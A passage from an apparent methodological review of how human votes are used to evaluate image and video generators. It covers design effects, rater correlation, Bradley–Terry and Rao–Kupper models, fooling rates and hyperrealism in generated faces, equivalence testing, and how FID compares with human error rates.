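Here m is the number of votes per pair and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same pair. When ρ is 0, votes on the same pair are no more alike than votes on different pairs. When ρ is 1, all five workers agree on every pair, and 640 votes carry only as much information as 128 independent votes. If votes are coded as "A" and "B", ρ is nearly the same quantity as Krippendorff's alpha. High agreement is reassuring about the raters, but it also means that each additional vote on a pair adds less information.

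With a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 640 votes carry about as much information as 291 independent ones, and z falls to 1.6, so the result is no longer significant. The 95% confidence interval for RMoCoGAN's score widens from roughly 51–59% to 49–61%.

Dandi and colleagues did not publish the individual votes, so the ρ of 0.3 is an assumption. The result is significant if ρ is below about 0.13. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which people compared stories written by AI models, found a correlation within pairs of 0.03 for overall preference. With that value, RMoCoGAN's z would be 2.3. With 0.45, the crowd workers' alpha for video quality in Zhang and colleagues' pilot, it would be 1.5. Dandi and colleagues paired unrelated clips at random, which probably made the votes much more one-sided for some pairs than for others and so raised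 ρ. RMoCoGAN may well be better than MoCoGAN on these faces, but 640 votes of this kind are not enough to establish that.

*AbsoluteDegradation*, the study of restored film, has the same problem and acknowledges it. Its tests treat about 235 votes per restoration model as independent, although they come from 29 clips with about eight votes each. For DeepRemaster, the new training method won 56.8% of the votes, with a p-value of 0.0425, meaning that two equal methods would produce a gap at least this large 4.25% of the time. A within-clip correlation of 0.02 would make this result non-significant. The 59.8% for RVRT would remain significant up to a correlation of about 0.19, and the 89.9% for BasicVSR++ would remain significant at any correlation.

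The study also reports that the new method won with all six models. If each result were a coin toss, all six would go the same way, for or against the method, only 3.1% of the time. This is useful extra evidence, but the six results are not fully independent either, because they all used the same clips and raters.

Running several tests also raises the chance of a false positive. If six independent comparisons are each between two equally good models, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required z from 1.96 to 2.64 for six comparisons.

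### Raters and pictures are both samples

Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about all the clips a model could produce and about people in general, so they have to treat both the clips and the raters as samples. Adding more of one cannot make up for a small, unrepresentative sample of the other.

Some people may consistently favour one model, perhaps because they like smooth skin. When every rater judges the same number of pairs, the design effect has an extra term for this:

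design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ(pair) + (v − 1) × ρ(rater)

Here v is the number of votes per rater. A rater correlation of 0.05 means that individual raters' long-run preferences typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. If 64 workers had each cast ten of the 640 votes, the design effect would be 2.65. If the same five workers had judged all 128 pairs, which the published settings allowed, it would be 8.55, and the 640 votes would be equivalent to 75 independent votes.

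The table gives z for each of Dandi and colleagues' results under these assumptions:

| Result | Preference score | Independent votes | ρ of 0.3 within pairs | Also five workers throughout, ρ of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RJGAN, MUG faces, video | 67.2% | 8.7 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| RJGAN, MUG faces, stills | 64.5% | 7.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| RMoCoGAN, MUG faces | 59.1% | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| RJVAE, sprites | 57.7% | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
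| RJGAN, near-infrared faces | 57.3% | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| RMoCoGAN, near-infrared faces | 54.8% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

RJGAN's 67.2% remains clearly significant after allowing for the correlation within pairs. It is only just significant in the last column, where having five raters raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.8. That column is a worst case, since more than five people probably took part. Whether four of the six results remain significant depends on a number that the paper does not give.

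Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring that the same people judge many items. They used ratings of text, such as 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each checked for safety. They simulated comparisons between two models by repeatedly resampling the data, with and without keeping track of who gave each rating. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for one measure was 0.019 when they ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 when they accounted for them.

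In a second collection, the same people had rated social media comments in batches of 20. When the simulation followed these batches, some measures needed 2,500 ratings instead of 500 to reach significance. The researchers describe this as a fivefold increase, but they tested only a few numbers of ratings, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true factor could be anywhere between two and ten.

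Raters can also vote alike because they share an employer, a region or working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a paper about the votes used to train chatbots, applies the design effect to such groups. It also describes a bias that the design effect doesn't account for. If a fifth of raters are in a condition that makes them 10 percentage points more likely to choose model A, A's score rises by two points on average, however many votes the researchers collect. A confidence interval doesn't include this bias because it measures only random sampling error.

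### Mixed-effects models and resampling

A mixed-effects model estimates the variation between pairs and between raters from the votes themselves, so researchers do not have to assume a value for ρ. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* uses this version:

log-odds that rater a prefers the first model on pair i = β₀ + uᵢ + vₐ

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that the rater prefers the first model and the chance that they do not. β₀ is the overall preference, and a value of zero means an even split. The terms uᵢ and vₐ are how far pair i and rater a depart from that overall preference. The statistical model treats both as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates their widths. If a few pairs or a few people account for most of a lead, the confidence interval for β₀ becomes wider.

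The study had 18 results, each based on 140 votes. Only five were clearly different from 50% under the mixed-effects model, which gave much wider intervals than an analysis that treated the votes as independent. Researchers need to record which rater cast each vote to use this model. Its estimates are also unreliable with very few raters. With only five, for example, there is little information about how much people differ.

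β₀ describes a typical rater looking at a typical pair, so converting it back to a percentage usually gives a figure somewhat further from 50% than the plain share of votes. A paper should report both or state which one it gives.

Another option is bootstrapping, in which researchers repeatedly draw a new random sample from their own data, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result to see how much it varies. What they resample determines which source of chance variation they measure. *PG-MAP* (2026), a study of image generation with 100 volunteer raters, resampled its 62 prompts and obtained an interval of 55.8% to 64.5% for one comparison. *Video2World* resampled the source videos. Neither resampled raters, so their intervals do not show how much the result would change with different people.

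Zhou and colleagues resampled only raters for HYPE, but each rater saw a random selection from 5,000 generated and 5,000 real images, so differences between raters' scores also reflect differences between the images they saw. Giving each rater a fresh selection is a simple way to include both kinds of variation in one calculation.

Some researchers avoid the correlation within pairs by counting each pair once. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) took the majority answer for each prompt, dropped ties, and tested whether one method won more prompts than the other. The test is sound if prompts are independent, but majority voting exaggerates the margin. If each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of choosing model A on every pair, A wins the majority on 68% of pairs. A majority-based score is therefore not directly comparable with a share of individual votes, such as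 RJGAN's 67.2%.

### More pairs or more votes per pair?

With a fixed budget, researchers can show many pairs to one person each or fewer pairs to several people. The design effect gives a clear answer if the aim is a precise preference score. With 640 votes, a within-pair correlation of 0.3 and no differences between raters:

| Pairs | Votes per pair | Equivalent number of independent votes |
|---|---|---|
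| 640 | 1 | 640 |
| 320 | 2 | 492 |
| 128 | 5 | 291 |
| 64 | 10 | 173 |

Dandi and colleagues could have made their votes more than twice as informative, without paying raters more, by generating 640 clips from each model instead of 128.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion with ratings of machine translations. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), in which crowd workers tested explanations of what individual parts of a neural network respond to, found that one or two raters per item gave the lowest error for most budgets. The researchers chose two raters and 90 items per explanation.

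Other studies reach the opposite conclusion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that, for a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item can give more reproducible results than collecting fewer. Pandita and colleagues also recommend more raters per item.

The two groups of studies mostly measure different things. Those that favour many ratings per item often test how well a model predicts the range of human answers to each item. If 30% of people find a comment offensive, one rating cannot show that. A preference score only needs the average over all pairs, and each new pair contributes to it. Pandita and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation. In the collection rated in batches, one rating per item was enough for a measure based on the most common answer, while measures based on the full spread of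 answers did best with between 4 and 40. But in the chatbot data, even the measure based on the most common answer needed 40. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also states that the best allocation depends on the objective, and cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that large budgets can favour more items under certain assumptions about two-way comparisons.

Whether more raters help depends on the number of comparisons and the scoring method. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that spreading a small number of comparisons over many judges could make its rankings worse, but more judges always helped when there were plenty of comparisons. Its method uses a separate summary of each judge, which is noisy when that judge has cast few votes. A plain preference score doesn't use these summaries, so it generally benefits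 from more raters even in a small study, provided they have learned the task.

It is still useful to collect several votes on some pairs, because one vote per pair gives no measure of agreement and makes it harder to spot careless raters or find which clips people dislike. A reasonable compromise is to collect five votes on a random tenth of the pairs and one on each of the rest, which is enough for a rough estimate of ρ.

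### How many votes are enough?

The required number of votes depends mainly on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. The table gives the votes needed for an 80% chance of a significant result:

| True preference score | Independent votes | Five votes per pair, ρ of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 200 | about 430 votes on 86 pairs |
| 55% | about 780 | about 1,730 votes on 345 pairs |
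| 52% | about 4,900 | about 10,800 votes on 2,160 pairs |

By this calculation, Dandi and colleagues' design could reliably detect a true preference of about 58% or more. The study of AI-written stories similarly calculated that, with 140 votes per match-up, it could detect a lead of about 13 percentage points within a match-up, or a gap of 18 points between two match-ups. The observed gap between two settings of the same model was 2.9 points, which was too small to show which setting was better.

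Otani and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from their 1,000 COCO captions, 500 times for each size, and checked how much the four generators' scores varied. With small samples, the score ranges overlapped and the ranking could easily change. They write in one place that consistent conclusions required more than 100 prompts, and in another that a stable ranking required more than 500. Both can be reasonable, because the number needed depends on which models are being compared. Stable Diffusion scored 1.32 points higher than LAFITE for fidelity, but GLIDE scored only 0.37 higher than CogView2. If the scores are equally variable, detecting the smaller gap takes about 13 times as many prompts.

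Otani and colleagues also collected 60 ratings for each of 13 photographs and 13 generated images. When they used only a few of the ratings, the generated images sometimes appeared to match their captions better than the photographs did, the opposite of the result in the main study. This test shows how much the results depend on which raters are chosen, but 13 captions are too few to show how much they depend on which images are chosen. As a simple, conservative rule, Otani and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than half a point on the five-point scale as a real difference.

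Zhou and colleagues chose 30 raters for HYPE after an extra test with 60 people. They estimated the confidence interval for groups of 10 to 120 raters and judged that it began to level off around 30. But 30 is not a natural cutoff, because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of raters, so quadrupling the raters always halves it. For the large faces from StyleGAN with truncation, 30 raters gave an error rate of 27.6% and an interval from 22.9% to 32.4%. With 120 raters, the interval would be about five points wide instead of ten, and the cost would rise from $60 to $240. Thirty raters were enough to distinguish this result from the 19.0% error rate without truncation, but would not be enough to distinguish two generators whose error rates differ by a couple of points.

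### Ranking several models

With more than two models, researchers often report each model's win rate, the share of votes it wins across its comparisons. This is fair only if every model faces the same opponents equally often. Suppose a strong model faces only a middling one and wins 60% of the votes. The middling model has a tenth of its comparisons against the strong one, winning 40% of the votes, and the rest against a weak one, winning 67%. Its win rate is then 64%, higher than the strong model's.

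The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by giving each model i a strength pᵢ and estimating all the strengths together:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A model twice as strong as its opponent wins two thirds of the votes. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so researchers can choose any scale. *Video2World* set the average rating at 1,000. The method is very similar to Thurstone's but uses a slightly different curve instead of the bell curve. On the MUG faces, RJGAN is 2.05 times as strong as MoCoGAN and RMoCoGAN is 1.44 times as strong, so RJGAN should win 59% of the votes against RMoCoGAN, the same figure that Thurstone's formula gave.

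The plain model has no place for ties, which is why some studies count each as half a win. The Rao–Kupper model, which Zhang and colleagues used, includes them with one extra number, θ:

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + θpⱼ)

P(tie) = pᵢpⱼ(θ² − 1) / ((pᵢ + θpⱼ)(θpᵢ + pⱼ))

The larger θ is, the bigger a difference has to be before raters notice it. When θ is 1, ties are impossible and the formula becomes Bradley–Terry. When θ is 1.5, two equal models each win 40% of the time and tie 20% of the time. If one model is twice as strong as the other, it wins 57% of the time, loses 25% and ties 18%. Frequent ties are therefore evidence that two models are close, and an analysis that discards ties loses that evidence.

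The strengths also show how far apart the models are, which a ranking does not. On video quality, the crowd workers' votes gave Gen2 a strength of 2.25, Pika 1.09, TF-T2V 0.90, VideoCrafter2 0.86 and Latte 0.80. Without ties, Gen2 would win about 67% of votes against Pika, but third-placed TF-T2V would win only 51% against fourth-placed VideoCrafter2.

A single score for each generative model cannot describe a cycle of preference. Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. With equal numbers of votes for each pairing, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split every time. If the researchers never compare A with C, Bradley–Terry ranks A first and predicts that A would get 84% of the votes against C, when A would really get 30%. Researchers can check for such errors by comparing the predictions with the actual votes for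 each pairing.

### Skipping comparisons

Comparing every pair of models quickly becomes expensive, so Zhang and colleagues developed a way to skip comparisons that are unlikely to change the ranking. Their videos from five generators for 200 prompts gave ten pairs per prompt, or 2,000 in total.

Before anyone voted, a program scored each video on seven automatic measures, including flicker and smoothness of motion. Raters first judged 200 pairs from prompts where these scores were close. The program then estimated the generators' strengths with the Rao–Kupper model and went through the remaining pairs in batches of 80, skipping some at random. It updated the strengths as new votes arrived and stopped once the generators' ranking on every question had stayed the same several times in a row.

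Each rater judged an average of 1,068 of the 2,000 pairs (53%). On all six questions, the resulting ranking matched the one from trained recruits who judged every pair. In simulations with two to four generators, the number of judgements grew almost in proportion to the number of generators, whereas the number needed for a full comparison grows roughly with the square of the number of generators.

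As published, the skipping rule makes a pair less likely to be skipped as the gap between the two generators grows. This seems to be backwards, because about three quarters of the skipped comparisons involved Gen2, the clear winner. Skipping them makes sense for a ranking, since more votes would only confirm that Gen2 was ahead, but it left a wide margin of error around Gen2's estimated strength. A developer who wants to know how far ahead the leader is would need those comparisons.

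A stable ranking also doesn't prove that neighbouring models differ. On video quality, VideoCrafter2 and Latte finished with strengths of 0.87 and 0.86, and their order could stay the same for several batches by chance. The reported margins of error come from resampling each rater's votes separately, so they don't measure how the results might change with five different raters. Skipping comparisons can also hide a cycle, because the missing votes might have revealed it.

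The best rule for choosing comparisons depends on the aim. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a method for finding the top items in a large collection, and tests it in simulations with a budget of four judgements per item. Each step uses either a thumbs-up rating of one item or a comparison of two. The method could help someone pick the best clips for a demonstration, but it would measure a generator's typical output poorly because it concentrates on the best items.

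### What papers report

Published papers rarely report enough detail for readers to apply any of this. Otani and colleagues found that none of the 20 text-to-image papers with a human evaluation reported agreement between raters. Eighteen reported the number of images or prompts, 11 reported the number of raters, and only four reported the number of ratings per sample, which is needed to calculate a design effect. Many papers used fewer than 100 samples per model.

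Video papers were little better, since Zhang and colleagues found only two that checked agreement. Their totals may be slightly off, because the published list includes at least two papers twice. The list also gives the number of annotators for *MoCoGAN* as 240, apparently a misreading of its 240 votes. A study with 240 raters would provide much stronger evidence than one with 240 votes from a few people.

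## What a fooling rate of 50 per cent shows

Researchers who test generated items against real ones often treat 50% as the finishing line. If raters are right only half the time, the argument goes, they must be guessing, so the output is indistinguishable from reality. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, put conclusions of this kind in their titles. The argument needs all of the following to be true:

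- 50% is the result that guessing would give.
- The raters were able to spot fakes and were trying to.
- They had enough time, and the pictures were large enough.
- Nobody hand-picked the generated items.
- The real items were a fair sample of reality.
- The average does not hide opposite errors.
- Failing to find a difference shows that there is none.

### Half of what?

Guessing produces a fooling rate of 50% in a paired test, but it can produce a different rate in a single-item test because raters may favour one answer. A single-item fooling rate therefore has to be read alongside the share of real items that the same raters judged to be real.

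In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, 20 reviewers labelled clips "Real", "Uncertain" or "Generated". They labelled 51.9% of the clips from one generator, Seedance 2.0, "Real", compared with 71.9% of the genuine clips. This gap corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5, so the reviewers could tell the two apart to some extent even though the fooling rate was close to 50%.

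HYPE's untimed test from 2019 can mislead in the opposite direction. Zhou and colleagues report an overall error rate of 50.7% for StyleGAN's small CelebA faces. Raters took 62.2% of the generated faces for real, but they also accepted 60.7% of the photographs and took the other 39.3% for fakes. Their d′ was practically zero (−0.04), so the errors were uneven because raters leaned towards answering "real", not because the fakes looked more real than the photographs.

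ProGAN's fooling rate on the same kind of faces was 46.2%, also close to half. Raters in that test judged 65.6% of the photographs to be real, which gives a d′ of 0.5.

### Faces that look more real than photographs

In a paired test, a fooling rate well above 50% means that raters are responding to some difference between generated and real items but misreading it. If they choose the generated face as the real one 70% of the time, reversing their answers would identify the fake 70% of the time. In a single-item test, the equivalent is a fooling rate above the rate at which raters accept real items as real, which makes d′ negative. Researchers call this hyperrealism.

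The best-known example comes from a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid. They showed 315 paid participants 128 faces one at a time, half of them made by StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020. Farid reports in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that average accuracy was 48.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the faces seemed to have passed the test.

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, split the same data by race:

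| Faces | Generated faces judged human | Real faces judged human |
|---|---|---|
| White | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| Other | 50.5% | 51.3% |

Participants were right about roughly 41% of the White faces and 50% of the others. They did clearly worse than guessing on White faces (d′ = −0.59), but these made up only a quarter of the set, so the overall average stayed near 50% and hid the poor result.

Miller and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which about 69% of the faces were White. They argue that a generator tends to produce faces close to the average of its training data, and that people mistake this typical look for a sign of a real person. In a second experiment, with 610 people, they identified features that separated real from generated faces, including proportions, familiarity and memorability. People misinterpreted these features, but a machine-learning program could use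 them to classify the faces with high accuracy, so the faces were distinguishable.

The effect also appeared in a new sample of 124 White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the generated White faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human. They saw the same faces as in 2022, so this confirms the result in new participants but doesn't test whether it holds for other faces. The rates for individual faces were often far from 50%. For example, 93% of participants judged one generated woman's face to be human, and 90% judged one real man's face to be generated.

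Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, found hyperrealism with a newer generator, StyleGAN3. In a single-item test, ordinary participants spotted 30–31% of the fakes. In a paired test, other participants found the fake in 42% of pairs. The paired result is stronger evidence because a general tendency to answer "real" cannot produce it.

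Kramer and colleagues later tested faces made with ChatGPT. In their first experiment, 110 people correctly identified an estimated 62% of the photographs and only 20% of the generated faces, with a d′ of −0.50. By the reasoning above, "indistinguishable" is the wrong word for this result, because people did respond to a difference. The researchers had adjusted the colour, brightness and blur of each generated face to match a particular photograph, removing clues that an unedited picture might have given.

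The effect does not appear in every study. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 participants real faces and faces generated with Adobe Firefly, each for 2.75 seconds. Participants were right 65.5% of the time (d′ = 0.85). They judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the generated ones to be real.

The type of generator may be one reason. Firefly is a diffusion model, which builds a picture by gradually removing noise, and Farid suspected that such models produced slightly less realistic faces than the StyleGAN family. But ChatGPT's faces also came from a diffusion model, so the type can't fully explain the difference. Ivory and colleagues also showed participants labelled examples of real and generated faces beforehand, and used only 20 generated faces. Hyperrealism is best understood as depending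 on which faces are shown and who judges them.

### Could these raters have seen the difference?

Carelessness can explain a result near 50%, but it is less likely to explain one reliably below 50%, such as 42%. In Gray and colleagues' single-item test, paid participants answered faster than unpaid volunteers (1.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.3), but the two groups did equally badly.

Raters can also be attentive and not know what to look for. When Nightingale and Farid gave 219 new participants a short training and told them after each face whether they were right, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 59.0%. Gray and colleagues used a five-minute training that pointed out faults such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, followed by ten practice faces with feedback. They tested people from Prolific and "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional ability to recognise faces:

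| Participants | Training | Fakes identified, single faces | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Prolific | None | 31% | 42% |
| From Prolific | Five minutes | 51% | 48% |
| Super-recognisers | None | 41% | 54% |
| Super-recognisers | Five minutes | 64% | 64% |

Training brought ordinary participants up to about the level of guessing. Trained super-recognisers found the fake in nearly two pairs out of three, so a researcher who tested only ordinary participants might wrongly conclude that StyleGAN3's faces were indistinguishable from photographs. Some of the gain from training may come from looking longer, since trained participants from Prolific took 4.1 seconds per pair instead of 2.2.

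Picture size matters as well as exposure time. StyleGAN's 50.7% error rate came from faces 64 pixels wide. On faces 1,024 pixels wide, its highest error rate was 27.6%. The two tests used different collections of photographs, so size may not account for the whole drop. Still, the 50.7% rate supports a claim about thumbnails but not about large portraits.

### Hand-picked output

Kamali and colleagues measured how much hand-picking images had raised the fooling rate. They reran the prompts behind 39 of their hand-picked images at least 11 times each and tested all 482 new images. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as generated than 408 of the new ones.

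For one portrait from Stable Diffusion, only 37% of answers were correct. Accuracy on 12 new images from the same prompt ranged from 42% to 83%, with a median of 59%. Testing only the first portrait would suggest that people do worse than chance, even though their accuracy on a typical image from that prompt was above chance.

The benefit of selection was largest for the most convincing images. Where accuracy on the hand-picked image had been between 30% and 50%, accuracy on the new images averaged 31 percentage points higher. Where it had been above 80%, the difference was four points. Part of this pattern is to be expected, because an exceptionally convincing image is likely to be more convincing than most others from its prompt. The researchers also did not always pick the best image available. For 21 of the 39 prompts, at least one of the new images was at least as hard to recognise as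 theirs.

Pavão also ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, arguing that people who post generated pictures online do the same. That is a good argument if the question is whether someone could deceive us with a picture, since a generator that produces one convincing image in twelve is enough for that. But it would be wrong to describe that generator's output in general as indistinguishable from photographs, because people can tell that the other eleven images are generated.

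### The photographs on the other side

Accuracy also depends on which real items researchers choose. In Kamali and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on individual photographs ranged from 28% to 92%. A test that used only the photographs at the bottom of that range would produce many more errors, even with the same generator. Portraits are a particular problem because photographers often retouch them, which can give a real face the smooth skin that people associate with AI.

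Zhou and colleagues took HYPE's real images from each model's training set. They warn that hyperrealism is relative to that set, and that some sets look less realistic because their images are small or not very varied. A model therefore has an easier task when its images are compared with blurry photographs than with sharp ones.

Even the same photographs can get different results when they are mixed with different fakes. Kramer and colleagues reused 96 of the real faces from Nightingale and Farid's 2022 study. Participants in the 2022 study saw them mixed with StyleGAN2 faces and recognised them as real 51% of the time. Kramer and colleagues' participants saw them mixed with faces generated by ChatGPT and recognised them as real 58% of the time. The two groups were different people, which may explain some of the gap, but raters probably also judge each picture against the others they have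 seen.

### What an average can hide

The split by race shows how an average can hide a group of pictures that people systematically misjudge. An average can also hide a mix of images that always fool raters and images that never do. If a generator produces equal numbers of each, its fooling rate is 50%, even though raters weren't guessing about any of them.

Real results lie in between. Accuracy on Pavão's images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each image received about 39 answers, and luck alone would have produced a range of roughly 34% to 74%, so some pictures really were much more deceptive than others. The crisis videos varied too. Three reviewers all labelled 1,080 of the generated clips "Real", and when two more reviewers checked these clips, both also labelled 633 of them (59%) "Real". If those two had each called a random 34% of generated clips real, which was the overall average, they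 would both have chosen "Real" for only about 12%.

People also differ in accuracy, though less than ranking them by score suggests. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, participants classified 18 videos each. The least accurate quarter got 45% right and the most accurate quarter 82%. With so few videos per person, much of that gap is due to chance. If everyone had been equally good, the bottom and top quarters would still have scored about 48% and 77%.

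### When no difference turns up

A study that finds no significant difference from 50% may be too small to detect one. Suppose raters find the fake in 52 out of 100 pairs. Guessing could easily produce that result, but so could a true detection rate of 60%.

To support a claim of "no difference", researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin around 50% within which they would consider any difference from guessing negligible, for example detection rates between 45% and 55%. They then test separately whether the data rule out a true rate of 55% or more and a true rate of 45% or less. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the result counts as equivalent to guessing within that margin. An easy check is whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

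The table shows what happens if the measured detection rate is 52% and the judgements are independent:

| Judgements | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent within 45–55%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.8–60.2% | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 49.4–54.6% | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 51.2–52.8% | Yes | Yes |

With 100 judgements, the study cannot establish anything useful. With 10,000, it shows that people can tell the difference, but only slightly better than by guessing. If the true rate is exactly 50 per cent, researchers need about 860 independent judgements for an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is within five points of 50, and about 5,400 for a margin of two points. They need more if the judgements are correlated.

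The margin is a matter of judgement, and five points allows more failures than it may seem to. If one generated image in ten is an obvious fake and the other nine are indistinguishable from real ones, raters will correctly identify the generated image in 55% of pairs. A developer might well object to a generator that produces an obvious fake one time in ten.

Gray and colleagues' results for untrained super-recognisers illustrate the difference between the two kinds of test. The super-recognisers got 54% of pairs right, and the researchers concluded that this group could not reliably tell the faces apart, because its d′ was not significantly above zero (p = 0.08). However, the 90% interval, calculated from the published average and spread, runs from about 50% to 58%. That is too wide to show that the group's accuracy was within five points of chance, so it remains unclear whether the group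 could tell the faces apart.

StyleGAN's result on small faces is stronger. The 95% interval for its error rate runs from 48.2% to 53.1%, well within five points of 50%. Its weakness is that the pictures are small, and collecting more votes would not fix that.

Pavão's title overstates the result. The 165 users averaged 53.3% in their first session, about three standard errors above 50%, so they were poor at identifying these images but not merely guessing.

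### A generator that copies

A generator that only reproduces its training photographs counts as realistic under Theis's definition, and it also passes this test perfectly. Raters who compare its output with other photographs will be right half the time, regardless of their skill, how long they look or how large the pictures are. This holds without hand-picking the output, and an equivalence test will succeed given enough votes.

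The argument's assumptions all hold, and its conclusion is true because the output is indistinguishable from photographs. Yet the generator cannot make a new picture. A fooling rate of 50 per cent is evidence that the output looks real, but not that the generator can produce original or varied images. To test for that, researchers have to compare the output with the training images.

A weaker version of this problem occurs in practice. Truncation raised StyleGAN's error rate on large faces by more than eight percentage points, which counts as an improvement by this measure, even though the generator was producing a narrower range of faces.

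### Detection rates in recent studies

Pavão's December 2025 study compared hand-picked Midjourney v7 portraits of men and women with 60 photographs from the web. Users were right 53.8% of the time across all sessions. They probably knew more about AI than most people, since many came through the researcher's professional and social networks.

People do better with video. *Sure Enough to Share?* appeared in November 2026, but its researchers collected the data a year earlier, using clips of everyday scenes from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. They received 1,058 complete responses from American adults and analysed 973, after removing likely bots and people whose videos had not loaded properly. The clips looped without sound. Participants were right 62.5% of the time and did not clearly favour either answer. The researchers had screened the generated clips for realism, so unscreened clips might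 have been easier to spot.

The study of crisis videos, from August 2026, is more useful for comparing generators, because reviewers judged nearly all of the 16,056 generated clips.

| Generated material | Generated items identified | Real items identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v7 portraits, hand-picked | 51.8% | 55.8% | 0.2 |
| Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney videos | 61.5% | 63.5% | 0.7 |
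| Crisis videos, all nine sources | 60.3% | 71.9% | 1.0 |
| Crisis videos, OmniWeaving | 75.8% | 71.9% | 1.4 |
| Crisis videos, Kling | 45.1% | 71.9% | 0.6 |
| Crisis videos, Seedance 2.0 | 40.7% | 71.9% | 0.5 |

The d′ values for the portraits and the crisis videos are calculated from the percentages. Participants in the two video studies identified generated clips at almost the same rate, but the crisis reviewers were better at recognising real ones and so have a higher d′. The crisis reviewers could answer "Uncertain", which counts as a failure to identify the clip. If half of those answers had been correct guesses, the reviewers would have correctly identified 63% of the generated clips and 75% of the real ones.

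The nine sources differ so much that their average describes none of them well. Reviewers identified 68.6% of the clips from open-source generators but only 52.9% of those from commercial ones. Every generated clip started from a frame of genuine footage, which gave the generators a realistic scene to continue. Clips made from text prompts alone might have been easier to recognise as generated.

Generators have improved since the researchers collected these clips, so people would probably do worse with clips from the newest ones. They would probably also do worse outside a test, because participants in all these studies knew that some items were fake and were looking for them. As Ivory and colleagues point out, someone who sees a picture in everyday life may have no reason to be suspicious.

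## How crowd verdicts compare with automatic measures and other judges

If crowd judgements measure realism, other measures of it should broadly agree with them. The best-known automatic measure often doesn't, and researchers usually conclude that the automatic one is wrong.

### Fréchet Inception Distance

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones, typically 50,000 of each. Inception-V3, a neural network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, first turns every image into 2,048 numbers. The formula then compares the averages of these numbers in the two sets (μ) and how they vary, separately and together (Σ):

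FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

The letters r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per image, the formula would reduce to (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. A lower FID is better. A generator that always produced the same excellent face would have a poor FID because its σg would be zero.

### FID and human error rates

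Stein and colleagues compared FID with people's judgements of 41 generators, all from 2023 or earlier. Each generator was trained on one of four datasets: CIFAR10, a set of tiny pictures of objects (13 generators), ImageNet (11), the FFHQ faces (9) or photographs of bedrooms (8). The study recruited 1,036 people from Prolific, each of whom saw the output of one generator. After 40 practice images, they judged 100 real and 100 generated images one at a time, with no time limit and with feedback after each answer. They gave over 207,000 answers in total, and each generator's score was the error rate of the people who judged it.

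Outside CIFAR10, the researchers found no strong correlation between FID and the error rate. Generators with practically the same FID could differ greatly in how often they fooled people:

| Images | Generator | FID | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | DiT-XL-2 | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| ImageNet | StyleGAN-XL | 2.91 | 15.3% |
| Bedrooms | ADM | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Bedrooms | Projected GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
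| Faces | InsGen | 3.46 | 25.5% |
| Faces | Projected GAN | 3.46 | 12.0% |

DiT-XL-2 and ADM are diffusion models, and the others are GANs (generative adversarial networks), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Diffusion models had the highest error rates on every collection except the faces, where the only one tested did about as well as the GANs. But GANs often had the better FID, which is why Stein and colleagues call the measure unfair to diffusion models. FID can also miss large differences between models of the same type, such as the two face generators in the table, which are both GANs.

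On ImageNet, the rank correlation between FID and the human error rate, calculated from the published figures, is −0.15. A value of 1 would mean that FID and people ranked the 11 generators in the same order. A version of DiT-XL-2 with stronger guidance had both the worst FID (17.24) and the highest error rate (33.0%). The researchers included it because its images are realistic but not very varied, so its poor FID is partly justified. Without it, the correlation is still only 0.14.

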